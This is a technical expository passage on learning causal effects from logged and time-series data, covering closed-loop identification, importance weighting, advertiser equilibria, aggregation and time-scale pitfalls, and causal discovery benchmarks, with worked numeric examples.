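Control engineers call this problem closed-loop identification. In *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification*, Abdalmoaty and Smith (2024) sort the solutions into direct, indirect and joint input-output methods.

The direct method fits the outcome to the recorded action and ignores the controller. It can work if there is a delay and the model describes the noise correctly. Let

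y(t+1) = a·y(t) + b·u(t) + v(t+1)

If each disturbance v is unpredictable from the past, the controller cannot have reacted to v(t+1) when it chose u(t), and the bias disappears. But disturbances such as weather tend to persist. The controller then reacts to today's disturbance, which is correlated with tomorrow's, and the bias returns unless the model correctly describes that persistence.

Even if the noise assumptions hold perfectly, the direct method needs the action to vary independently of the state. Suppose the controller always sets u(t) = −0.5·y(t). With a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, the equation becomes y(t+1) = 0.5·y(t) + v(t+1). With a = 0.5 and b = 0, it becomes the same equation. So a log recorded under this policy can't be used to distinguish a strong effect from no effect, however long it is. The two models make different predictions only if the policy changes. If the controller is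 switched off, for example, a deviation shrinks by 10% per step under the first model and by 50% under the second.

The indirect method fits the outcome to the excitation r, then uses the controller's known rule to calculate the effect. In the loop without delays, the response of y to r is T = b/(1 + bk), which is 2/11, so b = T/(1 − kT). The method needs no noise model, but the controller has to behave exactly as specified. If k is really 5 but the engineer believes it is 4.5, the estimate of b drops from 2 to 1. If the engineer believes it is 5.5, the formula divides by zero. This example is severe because the control is tight, but Evers and colleagues note that engineers often can't know the controller exactly.

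The joint method measures how both the action and the outcome respond to the excitation, as in the ratio of covariances above. It requires neither the controller's rule nor a noise model. (Evers and colleagues call this ratio "indirect", so the label doesn't reliably show which method an engineer used.) If the excitation repeats exactly, the engineer can also average the records over many repetitions, which removes most of the noise from both signals, and then divide the averaged outcome by the averaged action.

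Dividing by a noisy number is risky when the number might be near zero. Abdalmoaty and Smith point out that these estimates can have infinite theoretical variance in a finite sample, even though the estimates converge to the correct value as the data grow. They find that, for small noise, the variance grows with the square of the factor written above as 1 + bk, so the estimates are least accurate at the frequencies where the controller works best.

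Machine-learning versions of these methods appeared in 2025 and 2026. *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (Boroujeni, Meroi and colleagues, 2025) uses a fact that ordinary training ignores, that the existing controller kept the real system stable during data collection. Each candidate model consists of a trainable stable network and a copy of the controller, connected in a loop. If the controller is itself stable and there is a limit to how much it amplifies differences between its inputs, it will stabilize every model built this way, and every system it can stabilize can be represented this way. Training can then use the indirect method, with the network learning to map the excitation to the outcome.

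*Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (Meroi, Boroujeni et al., 2026) tests the idea on a simulated robot whose position, but not velocity, can be measured. It scores each model's fit, where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average position. The table shows the scores for the same type of network trained directly and indirectly.

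| Training data | Method | Fit with the old controller running | Fit without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak excitation, no noise | Direct | 95.3 | −27.6 |
| Weak excitation, no noise | Indirect | 96.5 | 64.4 |
| Strong excitation, heavy noise | Direct | 87.8 | −7.0 |
| Strong excitation, heavy noise | Indirect | 82.7 | 60.9 |

In the first pair, noise cannot explain the direct method's failure. The actions followed the controller so closely that the records contained little else. In the second pair, the direct model had not learned how the robot moves, but it did better as long as the old controller was running. An engineer who chose between the two models by their performance under that controller would have picked the direct one.

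In another simulation, the system was unstable without its controller. In 10 of 40 training runs, a standard network trained directly produced a model that the controller could not stabilize. The new design never did, as its theorem guarantees. However, the design assumes that the engineer knows the controller, and in nonlinear systems a bias remains that grows with the square of the noise. All the published tests are simulations of small systems.

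### How much excitation a system can afford

Excitation temporarily worsens the system's performance, so the engineer has to decide how much to use. In the loop without delays, a standard error of 0.1 requires n·var(r) to reach 12,100. The engineer could give r a standard deviation of 1 for 12,100 records, or 5 for 484 records. Either plan adds a total of 400 to the squared deviations of y. Weak excitation over a long period is better if a single large deviation could do damage, while a short, strong burst is better if the system is likely to change before a longer experiment ends.

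Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018, *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*) wanted to control the fans and water valves of several dozen cooling units in a Google data centre. Each unit already had a simple controller, which held the air leaving it at a fixed number of degrees above the temperature of the incoming water. Lazic and colleagues had plenty of logs from these controllers but suspected they were of little use. A model could fit the logs by learning the fixed offset, or by predicting that nothing changes, without learning what the fans and valves do.

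One study trained the same linear model on three sets of data and let each version run a cooling system for about a day. The third set came from a controller that acted at every step as if its current estimates were correct, with no deliberate exploration.

| Training data | Average cost of power and water |
|---|---|
| Three hours of random exploration | 110.2 |
| One week of logs from the existing controllers | 117.9 |
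| Three hours of acting on current estimates | 140.4 |

The week of logs contained 56 times as much data as the three hours of exploration but led to a higher cost. The third set did worst, although its actions covered a wider range than those in the logs. A wide range is evidently not enough if the actions still depend on the state.

The three versions ran on different days, so the comparison is rough. The costs in the table count only the times when temperature and pressure were close to their targets. Without that restriction, the first two averages were almost equal, at 115.9 and 116.6, but the version trained on logs was further from its targets. Lazic and colleagues then split the data by water temperature and server load, and the version trained on exploration was 3% to 11% cheaper than the one trained on logs in all four groups.

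During exploration, each fan speed and valve position took a random step up or down every 30 seconds. A limit on step size protected the hardware, and limits based on past operation kept the settings in a safe range. A model learned this way is reliable only within that range, where a linear approximation was good enough. Lazic and colleagues estimate that their controller could cut the cost of cooling the server floor by about 9%, although the old controllers were cheaper when the water was cool and the load was light.

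Learned cooling control has since become common, but the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that researchers still rarely connect the accuracy of a prediction to the energy it saves. Some engineers use physical knowledge to make up for uninformative logs. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) recommends constraints under which, for example, a higher coolant flow can never reduce the predicted cooling power. Such a constraint would have ruled out the estimate of −0.2 in the example above. But if b cannot be negative, the best fit to those records is b = 0, and the true value is 2. Knowing the direction of an effect can prevent some dangerous recommendations, but engineers still need excitation or physics to determine its size.

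### Scoring a policy that never ran

If the old policy chose its actions partly at random and recorded the probabilities, its logs can be used to estimate how a different policy would have performed. The method is called importance weighting. Each record counts in proportion to how much more often the new policy would have taken the logged action:

estimated score = (1/n) Σ yᵢ · π_new(aᵢ | sᵢ) / π_old(aᵢ | sᵢ)

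Here yᵢ is the outcome of record i, sᵢ the situation and aᵢ the action that the old policy took.

Suppose a website showed version A of a page in 9,000 trials and version B in 1,000, choosing at random with probabilities of 90% and 10%. A led to 540 purchases and B to 80. To estimate the purchase rate under a policy that shows each version half the time, the analyst gives each A trial a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and each B trial a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted purchases total 300 + 400 = 700, or 7% of the 10,000 trials, compared with 6.2% under the old policy.

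The estimate is less precise than one from 10,000 equally weighted trials, because 1,000 of the trials carry half the total weight. A common rule of thumb for the equivalent number of equally weighted trials is (Σw)² / Σw², which is 3,600 here. If the old policy had shown B only 1% of the time, the number would be about 400. If it had never shown B, there would be no B trials to reweight.

Bottou and colleagues explain why this works without a model of the users. The probability of a whole record is a product of factors, one for each step from the user's search to the click. A new policy changes only the factor for the action, so all the others, including unknown ones, cancel between the numerator and denominator of the weight. Replaying the log through a simulator requires knowing every step between the action and the outcome. A weight is valid only if the recorded probability is the one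 the system used, and if the random draw did not depend on anything else that affects the outcome.

Bottou and colleagues applied this method to Bing's reserves, the minimum scores that ads need for a prominent position. Unlike the click data discussed earlier, these data came from deliberate randomization. For each page, the engine multiplied the reserves by a random number that averaged 1 and fell between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. They collected records of 22 million pages over five weeks. They could then use the same data to estimate the number of ads, the number of clicks and the revenue under many other settings.

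As a check on the method, a separate group of pages ran with reserves about 18% lower, and the measured results closely matched the estimates. Compared with pages that ran without randomization, the randomized pages showed a small but statistically significant increase in prominent ads and no significant difference in clicks or revenue.

The uncertainty grew sharply for settings outside the range the engine had used, where a few records get enormous weights and dominate the estimate. Bottou and colleagues drop the records with the largest weights and calculate how much this could change the estimate. The weights should average 1. If those that remain average 0.93, the log has too little evidence about roughly 7% of what the new policy would do. For an outcome between 0 and 1, the true score could then be up to 0.07 above the estimate, apart from ordinary sampling error. More records of the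 same kind reduce the sampling error, but covering the missing 7% requires wider randomization.

Delayed effects make the problem much harder, because when a policy acts several times before the outcome appears, the weights at each step multiply. If the logged policy split its choices 90/10 between two actions and the new policy would split them 50/50, reweighting keeps 36% of the information at one step but only 0.6% over five. At that rate, 10,000 logged sequences would be about as informative as 60 sequences from the new policy. Few logs are large enough to score a new policy this way over weeks of repeated decisions.

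### Reactions outside the log

Analysts usually avoid such long sequences by treating each record as a separate trial. Bottou and colleagues call this the isolation assumption, meaning that the outcome of one trial does not affect the others. In a structural causal model, the variables from outside the equations, such as the users' intentions and the advertisers' stock of ads, are then drawn independently for each trial from a fixed distribution.

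The assumption is false for a search engine, though only slightly for any one page. The engine serves thousands of pages a second, and each slightly affects one user's satisfaction and a few advertisers' returns. Over several weeks, these effects add up to a measurable change. The reserve experiment could not detect them because it randomized each page separately, without regard to the user. Someone who saw extra ads on one page might see fewer on the next, so users never experienced the new policy as a lasting change.

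The estimates therefore show only how the system would have performed if users and advertisers had not reacted. Bottou and colleagues recommend stating this openly and tracking other measures that may reveal a reaction before it shows up in revenue, such as human judges' ratings of ad relevance and the advertisers' surplus (the value they get from clicks minus what they pay). A live experiment can capture some of the reactions directly, but it is hard to keep treated and untreated groups separate because advertisers compete in the same auctions.

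Another approach is to estimate the advertisers' reaction instead of assuming there is none. Bottou and colleagues borrow the quasi-static method from physics. They imagine the engine's operator changing a setting θ so slowly that the advertisers always keep up and the system moves through a series of equilibria. They then use data from the current equilibrium to estimate how a small change in θ would shift it.

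It begins with what an advertiser wants. Let b now stand for the advertiser's bid, V for the value of a click to the advertiser, Y for the expected number of clicks and Z for the expected payment. The advertiser's gain is

U = V·Y − Z

At the best bid, a small increase brings in extra clicks that are worth exactly what they cost:

V·(∂Y/∂b) − (∂Z/∂b) = 0, so V = (∂Z/∂b) / (∂Y/∂b)

The operator can thus work out what a click is worth to the advertiser from how clicks and payments respond to the bid. Measuring those responses takes randomization, but the operator may not randomize the bids, because advertisers expect to pay prices based on the bids they made. Bottou and colleagues showed that the operator can randomize the click estimate instead. An ad's score is the bid times the click estimate, so multiplying the estimate by a random factor affects the ranking in the same way as multiplying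 the bid by that factor. The operator can charge prices as if the estimate had changed and analyse the data as if the bid had changed.

The next step is to find the new best bid. Call the left side of the equilibrium condition F(b, θ). It has to remain zero after θ changes, which gives

db/dθ = −(∂F/∂θ) / (∂F/∂b)

and the full effect on revenue is

dZ/dθ = ∂Z/∂θ + (∂Z/∂b)·(db/dθ)

The first term is the effect with bids held fixed, which importance weighting estimates under the isolation assumption. The second is the effect of the advertiser's reaction. With many advertisers, each bid affects the others' clicks and prices, so the single equation for db/dθ becomes a system of linear equations.

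An invented example shows how much the second term can matter. Let the number of clicks be Y = 100b and their total cost be Z = 50θb², where b is the bid and θ = 1. If the advertiser bids $2, there are 200 clicks for $200, and the formula gives V = 100θb/100 = $2. The operator then raises prices by increasing θ by 1%. If the bid stayed fixed, as the isolation assumption implies, revenue would rise by 1%, to $202. But the best bid is V/θ, so the advertiser lowers it to $1.98, and revenue falls by about 1%, to $198.

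The method fails for advertisers whose logs contain too little information. If an ad rarely appears, the operator cannot estimate how its clicks and payments respond to the bid. Some advertisers bid extremely high to capture every opportunity. Small changes to their bids affect neither clicks nor payments, so the formula for V becomes zero divided by zero. Imposing a maximum bid on them yields only a lower bound on V. Firms that do not currently advertise are missing from the logs, although a better system might attract them.

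It also fails when an advertiser has no satisfactory bid left. The linear equations then nearly lack a unique solution, and the advertiser's next move, which may be to leave, depends on factors outside the model. The derivatives describe only small changes, so they are a poor guide to a complete redesign of the auction.

All of this assumes that advertisers know how their bids affect clicks and payments and choose the best one. Bottou and colleagues doubt that this holds exactly, but think it reasonable to suppose that the most active advertisers have tried small variations and kept what worked. They propose treating users the same way, through experiments on how users respond to better or worse ads, and acknowledge that nobody had yet carried out the full programme.

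The equations also don't show how long the system takes to reach the new equilibrium, or whether it reaches it at all. If advertisers respond to last month's returns, bids could keep overshooting, like the factory backlog when the manager corrected it using last week's figures. An operator who knew the equilibrium exactly would then still not know next month's revenue.

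## Choosing the time span, area and level of detail

An action can raise an outcome next month but lower it once the system reaches equilibrium. The effect a model learns depends on the time span of its data. The size of the areas and the level of detail also matter, because sums and averages can hide an effect or reverse its sign.

### One action, two signs

Suppose an app starts sending its users daily reminders. Let u be 1 while the reminders are on and 0 while they are off. Let s be the users' weariness, which moves 2% of the way towards u each day, and let y be the change in daily visits per user:

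y = u − 1.5s

After t days of reminders, s is 1 − 0.98^t, so

y = 1.5 × 0.98^t − 0.5

The change is +1 at first, zero after about 54 days and −0.5 in the end.

An analyst would find an average gain of 0.87 visits per user per day in a 10-day experiment, but an average loss of 0.25 in a 300-day one, with a loss of 0.5 on the final days. All these figures are correct, but the 10-day figure is a poor guide even to a 10-day campaign. The campaign brings 8.7 extra visits per user while it lasts, then reduces visits by 13.7 per user while the weariness fades (an example of carryover).

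The short experiment would favour keeping the reminders whenever it was run, even though visits would eventually recover without them. After a year of reminders, for example, y is −0.5, and turning them off for a few days lowers it to nearly −1.5.

Old records can give another answer. Suppose u drifted up and down for years, for reasons unrelated to anything else that affects visits, and the correlation between its values k days apart was α^k. With unlimited data, a regression of y on the same day's u then gives a coefficient of 1 − 0.03α/(1 − 0.98α).

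| α | Roughly how long u stays high or low | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 day | +1.00 |
| 0.9 | 10 days | +0.77 |
| 0.99 | 100 days | 0.00 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 days | −0.43 |

An analyst whose records had α = 0.99 would conclude that reminders do nothing, even though there is no confounding here. *Structural causal models for macro-variables in time-series* (Janzing, Rubenstein and Schölkopf, 2018) attributes this kind of error to regressing on a single day's u when a lasting intervention sets u on every day. The paper replaces the single day's value with a weighted average of past values. In this example the weights fall by 2% a day, and a regression on both today's u and that average gives the correct coefficients, +1 and −1.5. The analyst has to know or estimate the 2% rate.

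Janzing and colleagues also show that in a linear system whose equations stay the same, each frequency in the cause affects only the same frequency in the outcome. Visits rise and fall with u in cycles shorter than about 440 days and move in the opposite direction in longer cycles. An analyst can therefore look for a change of sign by estimating the effect separately for fast and slow variation.

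Weariness takes about 150 days to complete 95% of its change, so a much shorter record can't show the full effect. But a very long record may mix periods in which the system behaved differently. *On the Three Demons in Causality in Finance* (Dong, Dai and colleagues, 2024) compares the daily returns of Pfizer and Boeing shares from 2019 to 2023. The correlation was fairly weak in 2019, much stronger in late 2020, when vaccine news may have lifted hopes for air travel, and weak again by 2023. An estimate from all five years would average over these periods. One method the paper describes adds the date as a variable, which helps identify the equations that changed.

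### Sampling more slowly than the loop

Suppose that high demand raises tomorrow's price, and that a high price lowers tomorrow's demand:

price(t+1) = 0.5 · demand(t) + noise
demand(t+1) = −0.5 · price(t) + noise

Daily records show which change came first. In monthly averages this order almost disappears, because the average of "yesterday's demand" over a month is nearly the same number as the average of "today's demand". Dong and colleagues show that for a linear system the difference shrinks to nothing as each average covers more steps. The equations become

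average price = 0.5 · average demand + noise
average demand = −0.5 · average price + noise

Monthly averaging makes the two delayed effects look simultaneous, as in the weekly totals of aspirin and headaches described earlier. If the two noise terms have equal variance, the effects cancel and the monthly averages are uncorrelated. The correlation is positive if demand is noisier and negative if price is noisier, but in none of these cases does it measure either effect.

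Slow sampling is a particular problem for Granger causality, the oldest of the common methods for finding causes in time series. A variable x "Granger-causes" y if past values of x improve a forecast of y that already uses y's own past and the other recorded variables. Because this definition is about prediction, an analyst who reads it causally has to assume that no unrecorded variable drives both x and y, that the relations between variables stay the same over time, and that the samples are frequent enough to show the delay between cause and effect.

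Suppose x varies independently from day to day, and one unit of x raises y by 0.8 on the next day. In weekly averages, six-sevenths of the effect falls in the same week and one-seventh in the next. A Granger test uses only past weeks, so it estimates an effect of about 0.11 and needs far more data to detect it.

The test can also find an effect in the wrong direction. Suppose x is now persistent, so that a low value today makes a low value tomorrow likely. Suppose also that two weeks have the same average x, but one ends with an unusually low value. That value comes too late to reduce y that week, so y is higher than in the other week. The following week's x also tends to be lower, because it starts from a low value. Past y therefore helps to forecast x, although y has no effect on x. Dong and colleagues note that earlier econometric studies found Granger tests sensitive to averaging over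 time.

If the system is linear and each average covers many time steps, Dong and colleagues recommend using methods designed for simultaneous data instead of trying to model delays. With weekly averages of a daily process, some of the effect is still delayed, so neither kind of method fits exactly.

### Searching for causes in time series

PCMCI, a widely used method, works in two stages. For each variable, it first collects past values of all the variables and drops those that add no information about that variable once others are held fixed. It then tests each possible link again while holding fixed the likely causes of both the earlier and the later variable. This second stage removes many false links that arise because both series are persistent. The basic version assumes that the records include all common causes, that links and delays stay the same, that nothing acts within a time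 step, and that faithfulness holds, which a good controller violates. A later version, PCMCI+, allows effects within a time step.

Convergent cross mapping is based on the idea that if sea temperature affects a fish population, the population's history should contain traces of the temperature. The method finds past periods in which the population moved much as it has recently, and uses the temperatures of those periods to estimate the current one. If the estimates become more accurate as the record gets longer, this counts as evidence that temperature affects the fish. The method estimates the cause from the effect, so the direction is easy to get backwards. It assumes a mostly deterministic system that keeps returning to similar states. If a strong outside force synchronizes two variables, each can be estimated from the other's history, whichever way the causation runs.

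Rivers provide a rare test on real data with known answers, because water flows downstream. Stein, Shadaydeh and colleagues (*CausalRivers*, 2025) collected flow measurements every 15 minutes for five years from 666 stations in eastern Germany and 494 in Bavaria. They tested how well several methods could identify which stations affected which within small groups. The scores below are the probability that a method ranks a true link above a false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

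| Method | Five connected stations | Five stations with a hidden common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Granger test | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Rule: the smaller river flows into the larger | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Rule: the series that leads is the cause | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| PCMCI | 0.65 | 0.64 |

PCMCI did better in some other groups, reaching 0.83 for two linked stations and an unconnected one. But simple rules often matched the specialized methods. Stein and colleagues name two likely difficulties, which are that rain falls on many stations at once and that the delay between two stations keeps changing because a full river flows faster. They chose each method's settings, including time steps from 15 minutes to a day, by looking at the answers, so someone without the answers would probably do worse.

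More data did not always improve the scores. On 42 stations around the Elbe, the linear Granger test scored 0.85 with five years of data, 0.86 with a single dry month and 0.83 with a month that included a flood. In the same order, PCMCI scored 0.60, 0.69 and 0.60, and DYNOTEARS, which fits all the links at once, scored 0.79, 0.60 and 0.80. DYNOTEARS perhaps scored lower on the dry month because little happens in one.

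Rivers have no feedback from downstream to upstream, so they are an easier test than a market. The benchmarks listed in *AutoCause* (2026) include an industrial process with 33 variables and feedback. Company accounts are closer to the data many builders have. *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,901 American firms over 31 quarters, with 71 types of corporate action and 11 items from the accounts. Experts judged which actions directly affect which items.

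When Jonnalagedda and colleagues compared the items for each action, plain correlation at a delay scored 0.824. The linear Granger test scored 0.620, PCMCI+ 0.650 and the best discovery method 0.700. Much of the high score reflects differences between items, because counting how often the experts linked an item to other actions scored 0.860 without any data. When they compared the actions for each item, correlation scored 0.643 and no discovery method scored above 0.579. The experts may be wrong about some links, and PCMCI+ ran in a restricted form because the full search was too slow. Here too, the researchers used the answers to choose settings.

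Some of the difficulty comes from the data. Jonnalagedda and colleagues added artificial effects to the records and found that a simple test could detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations 80% of the time only if the action occurred at least about 752 times. Forty of the 71 actions occurred fewer times than that. A typical action also shared its quarter with another action 89% of the time, and quarterly records do not show which came first.

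### When the end state is enough

A builder who cares only about the long run can sometimes ignore how the system gets there. Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013) work out when this is safe in *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*. They start with an equation for each variable's rate of change. At equilibrium every rate is zero, which leaves one equation per variable. They label each equation with the variable whose rate it described, and represent an intervention on a variable by replacing the equation labeled with it.

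A bath with an open drain shows why the labels matter. Let depth be in centimetres and flows in litres per minute:

rate of change of depth = inflow − outflow
rate of change of outflow = 2 · depth − outflow

At equilibrium, the bath's equations are "inflow = outflow", which is labelled "depth", and "outflow = 2 · depth". With an inflow of 10, the bath settles at an outflow of 10 and a depth of 5. Suppose somebody then holds the depth at 8 by adding water. Replacing the equation labelled "depth" with "depth = 8" correctly gives an outflow of 16. Without the labels, someone might replace the second equation instead and wrongly predict an outflow of 10.

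The method also requires the system to settle into the same state from any starting point, both before and after the intervention. If somebody pumps water out at a fixed 8 litres per minute instead of letting it drain, the bath overflows. The problem is visible in the equilibrium equation for depth, which becomes 0 = 10 − 8 and has no solution. In Mooij and colleagues' model of rabbits and wolves, the failure can't be seen from the equilibrium equations, because they have a solution with both species present but the populations circle around it forever.

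As with the advertisers' bids, a correct equilibrium model omits the speed of the change. In Mooij and colleagues' example of weights connected by springs, friction brings the weights to rest but does not appear in the equations for where they come to rest. The app's equilibrium model is y = −0.5u whether weariness moves 2% or 20% of the way to equilibrium each day, but the effect turns negative after 54 days at 2% and after 5 days at 20%.

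An ordinary equilibrium model also cannot represent an intervention that keeps changing, such as a price that rises every summer. *From Deterministic ODEs to Dynamic Structural Causal Models* (Rubenstein, Bongers and colleagues, 2016) extends the approach by replacing the fixed end state with a long-run pattern, such as a repeating cycle. The equations become complicated even for a few weights on springs, and the paper leaves estimating them from data to later work.

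Saha, Rathore and Garain (2025) prove in *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* that equations with loops have exactly one solution if applying them to any two sets of values always shrinks the difference between the sets by at least some fixed factor. The monthly price and demand equations meet this condition because each application halves the difference. The guarantee still holds after interventions that add a constant to a variable's equation or weaken its response. It does not cover interventions that strengthen a response, the kind that made the factory's backlog swing more widely.

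### When a total can be a cause

A total can predict an outcome well even when changing the total has no definite effect on that outcome. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) uses total cholesterol as an example. On the medical view it cites, LDL cholesterol raises the risk of heart disease and HDL cholesterol lowers it. (HDL's protective role is disputed, but the example needs only two parts with opposite effects.) Suppose the risk score is 2 · LDL − HDL. A diet that adds 10 units of LDL raises the score by 20, and a diet that adds 10 units of HDL lowers it by 10. Both diets raise total cholesterol by 10, so raising total cholesterol by 10 has no single effect on risk. This may be why early diet experiments contradicted each other.

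Rubenstein and colleagues turn this into a general condition, which they call an exact transformation. It involves a detailed model, a coarse model, a rule for computing the coarse variables, and a list of interventions of interest. For each intervention on the list, there are two ways to get a prediction:

1. Intervene in the detailed model, then compute the coarse variables from the result.
2. Translate the intervention into coarse terms, then intervene in the coarse model.

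The detailed and coarse models have to give the same probabilities for matching interventions. Every coarse intervention must also correspond to at least one detailed intervention, and if one detailed intervention adds to another, its coarse version must add to the other's coarse version. Total cholesterol fails as a coarse variable because two diets can have the same coarse description but different results.

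Averages meet the condition in a linear system if each part of the cause has the same total effect. Suppose a firm advertises in two towns. A euro spent in the first brings in 3 euros of sales there and 1 in the second, while a euro spent in the second brings in 4 there. Each euro adds 4 euros of sales in total, so total spending is a valid cause of total sales. If a euro spent in one town brought in 3 euros altogether and a euro spent in the other brought in 5, a budget of 10 euros could bring in anything from 30 to 50, depending on how the firm split it. If the firm always split it equally, the result would be 40 every time. Whether a total is a valid cause depends partly on which interventions are on the list.

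Rubenstein and colleagues prove that the same condition covers equilibrium models of linear systems that settle down while the outside influences on them stay constant. The app's users would meet this requirement if u changed only once every few years, but not if it changed every week.

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argue that the condition is too permissive. Suppose a drug cures every patient who would have stayed ill without it but prevents all the others from recovering, and the two groups are the same size. Half the patients end up well with or without the drug, so matching probabilities cannot distinguish it from a drug that does nothing. Beckers and Halpern propose stricter definitions that require the two models to agree under every possible set of background conditions. In the strictest version, each coarse variable summarizes a separate group of detailed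 variables. They advise against adding variables together if equal sums can lead to different outcomes.

Adding up many individuals can also create false links. Suppose Y affects both X and Z, which do not affect each other. Within one individual, X and Z are independent once Y is known. If the effects are linear, the same holds for sums, because the total of Y determines everything that X and Z have in common. But suppose X and Z both increase with Y². A pair of individuals with Y values of 5 and 5 has the same total Y as a pair with 0 and 10, but the squares add up to 50 for the first pair and 100 for the second. Among pairs with the same total Y, those with a high total X therefore also tend to have a high total Z. A search for causes could wrongly find a direct link between X and Z.

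*On the Recoverability of Causal Relations from Bulk Gene Expression Data* (Luo, Sun and Zhang, 2026) measured this in simulations with 1,000 runs per setting. When the effects were linear, averaging lowered the score of a test of this kind of independence only slightly, from 0.943 to 0.932. When the effects were nonlinear, the score fell from 0.846 to 0.402. Taking medians instead of averages lowered the score sharply even for linear effects, from 0.960 to 0.256.

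The problem matters in genetics because many measurements add up a gene's activity over thousands of cells. Luo and colleagues examined eight real datasets and found that the relationship between most pairs of genes was not close to linear. A curved relationship may be close to a straight line if the individuals in each sum differ very little, so the problem is likely to be worst for sums over very different people or places.

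### Areas and borders

Geographers have long known that redrawing the boundaries on a map can change correlations, and they call this the modifiable areal unit problem. Suppose traffic on a ring road passes through blocks 1 to 8 in order and then returns to block 1, and each closed lane causes one unit of queue in the block just before it.

| Block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
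| Closed lanes | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Queue | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Across single blocks, the correlation between closures and queues is 0. Grouping blocks 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on changes it to +1, while starting the groups at block 2 changes it to −1. With groups of four, every group has 4 closed lanes and 4 units of queue, so there is no variation to correlate. Real maps are less regular and the changes are usually smaller, but they also occur because some effects cross the borders between groups, and where the borders lie determines which ones.

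Using larger areas can also make correlations stronger. Suppose regional income affects both cycling and restaurant visits, which do not affect each other. Separate local factors also affect each one, and cause nine times as much variance between neighbourhoods as income does. The correlation between cycling and restaurant visits is then 0.1 across single neighbourhoods, 0.5 across groups of nine from the same region and 0.92 across groups of a hundred. Averaging removes most of the local variation but keeps the effect of income. A model using the larger areas would predict restaurant visits much better, but building cycle lanes would still not increase visits.

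Climate researchers face the same choice when they study how one region affects another, such as whether sea temperatures in the Pacific influence air pressure over the Atlantic. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (Ninad, Wahl and colleagues, 2025) describes problems with both common approaches. Treating each grid point as a separate variable requires a huge number of tests, and the resulting graph depends on the grid's resolution. Averaging each region first takes much less computation but can hide the link. For example, warming in the western Pacific and cooling in the eastern Pacific may together affect the Atlantic while leaving the Pacific's average temperature unchanged.

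Ninad and colleagues prefer to treat a region's values as one variable with many components rather than average them, although this makes the independence tests difficult. When averaging is unavoidable, they propose scores for how well tests on the averages agree with tests on the detailed data. A program then makes the averages more or less detailed until the score is good enough. They warn that this only helps to find links. For estimating the size of an effect, they recommend the detailed variables unless there is good reason to trust the averages.

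### Checks at several scales

The most direct way to check the time span is to estimate the effect separately for each delay after the action, up to the end of the period the decision concerns. If the estimates are still changing when the data end, the record is too short to estimate the final effect.

The builder can then repeat the analysis with several time steps. If an effect is linear and runs one way, its coefficients should add up to about the same total whichever time step is used. In the weekly example above, 0.69 in the same week and 0.11 in the next add up to the daily effect of 0.8. If the total changes a lot, the system may have a feedback loop that is faster than the sampling, or the effect may be nonlinear.

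To test the choice of area, the builder can try smaller and larger units, move the borders by half a unit, and add the neighbours' values as inputs. On the ring road, a regression that included closures in the next block would correctly estimate that each closed lane adds one unit of queue. To test a total, the builder can compare cases in which different parts of it changed. If the effect of a euro on sales depends on the town where it is spent, the model needs to treat the towns separately.

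Jonnalagedda and colleagues suggest a way to check searches for the effects of dated actions. They kept each action with its firm but moved its date by at least five quarters, which put the true effects outside the four quarters that the methods examined, and then reran the search. The best discovery method's score fell only from 0.700 to 0.643, so most of its apparent success came from which firms took which actions, and very little from the timing.

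An estimate can pass every check on time steps and areas and still be wrong. For example, cycling and restaurant visits are positively correlated at every size of area because regional income affects both. The builder can also add a known effect to real records, such as a gain that turns into a loss after 54 days, and run the whole analysis on the altered records. If the analysis finds only the gain, it would also miss a real effect of that kind.

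## Choosing inputs and training data that separate causes from effects

An input can predict a target well without causing it. It may be an effect of the target, reveal what the old policy did, or have always varied with the true cause. Testing on held-out records doesn't expose the problem, because the same relation holds in them. The relation can break once the model's output influences its inputs, or once somebody changes one variable without the other.

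Suppose a cause x has a variance of 1, the target y is x plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another input z is y plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. This makes z an effect of y. With unlimited data, a regression on x alone explains 80% of the variance in y. Adding z raises this to 96% and gives

ŷ = 0.2x + 0.8z

No other forecast from these inputs has a smaller average squared error. But suppose the model now replaces the process that used to produce y, so that z follows the model's own previous output, z(t) = g·ŷ(t−1). If x stays constant and g is between 0 and 1.25, the output settles at

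ŷ = 0.2x / (1 − 0.8g)

With g = 1, this is the correct value, x, although the model takes about three steps to get halfway there from zero. If the loop loses half the signal at each step (g = 0.5), the output settles at a third of the correct value. Above g = 1.25, the output grows without limit. The regression on x alone had the worse score, but it gives the correct value immediately in all these cases.

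### Rain as a sign of convection

Storm clouds are smaller than the grid cells of most climate models, so modellers use a separate formula to estimate convection, the upward transport of heat, moisture and momentum by rising air in these clouds. Heuer, Schwabe and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable multiscale Machine Learning-Based Parameterizations of Convection for ICON*, trained networks to replace that formula. They took two months of detailed simulations of the tropical Atlantic, with cells about 2.5 km wide, averaged the data over cells about 80 km wide, and had the networks estimate the upward flows lost in the averaging. The inputs for each column of air were wind, energy, water vapour, cloud water, cloud ice, rain and snow.

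The best network explained about 90% of the variance in held-out data. To see which inputs it relied on, Heuer and colleagues calculated Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs. Rain accounted for more than half of the total, and snow came second. Convection produces rain, so rain in a column is a good sign that convection is under way. Inside a climate model, however, the network has to produce the convection before that rain can fall. A second version, trained without rain and snow, explained only about 3 percentage points less of the variance.

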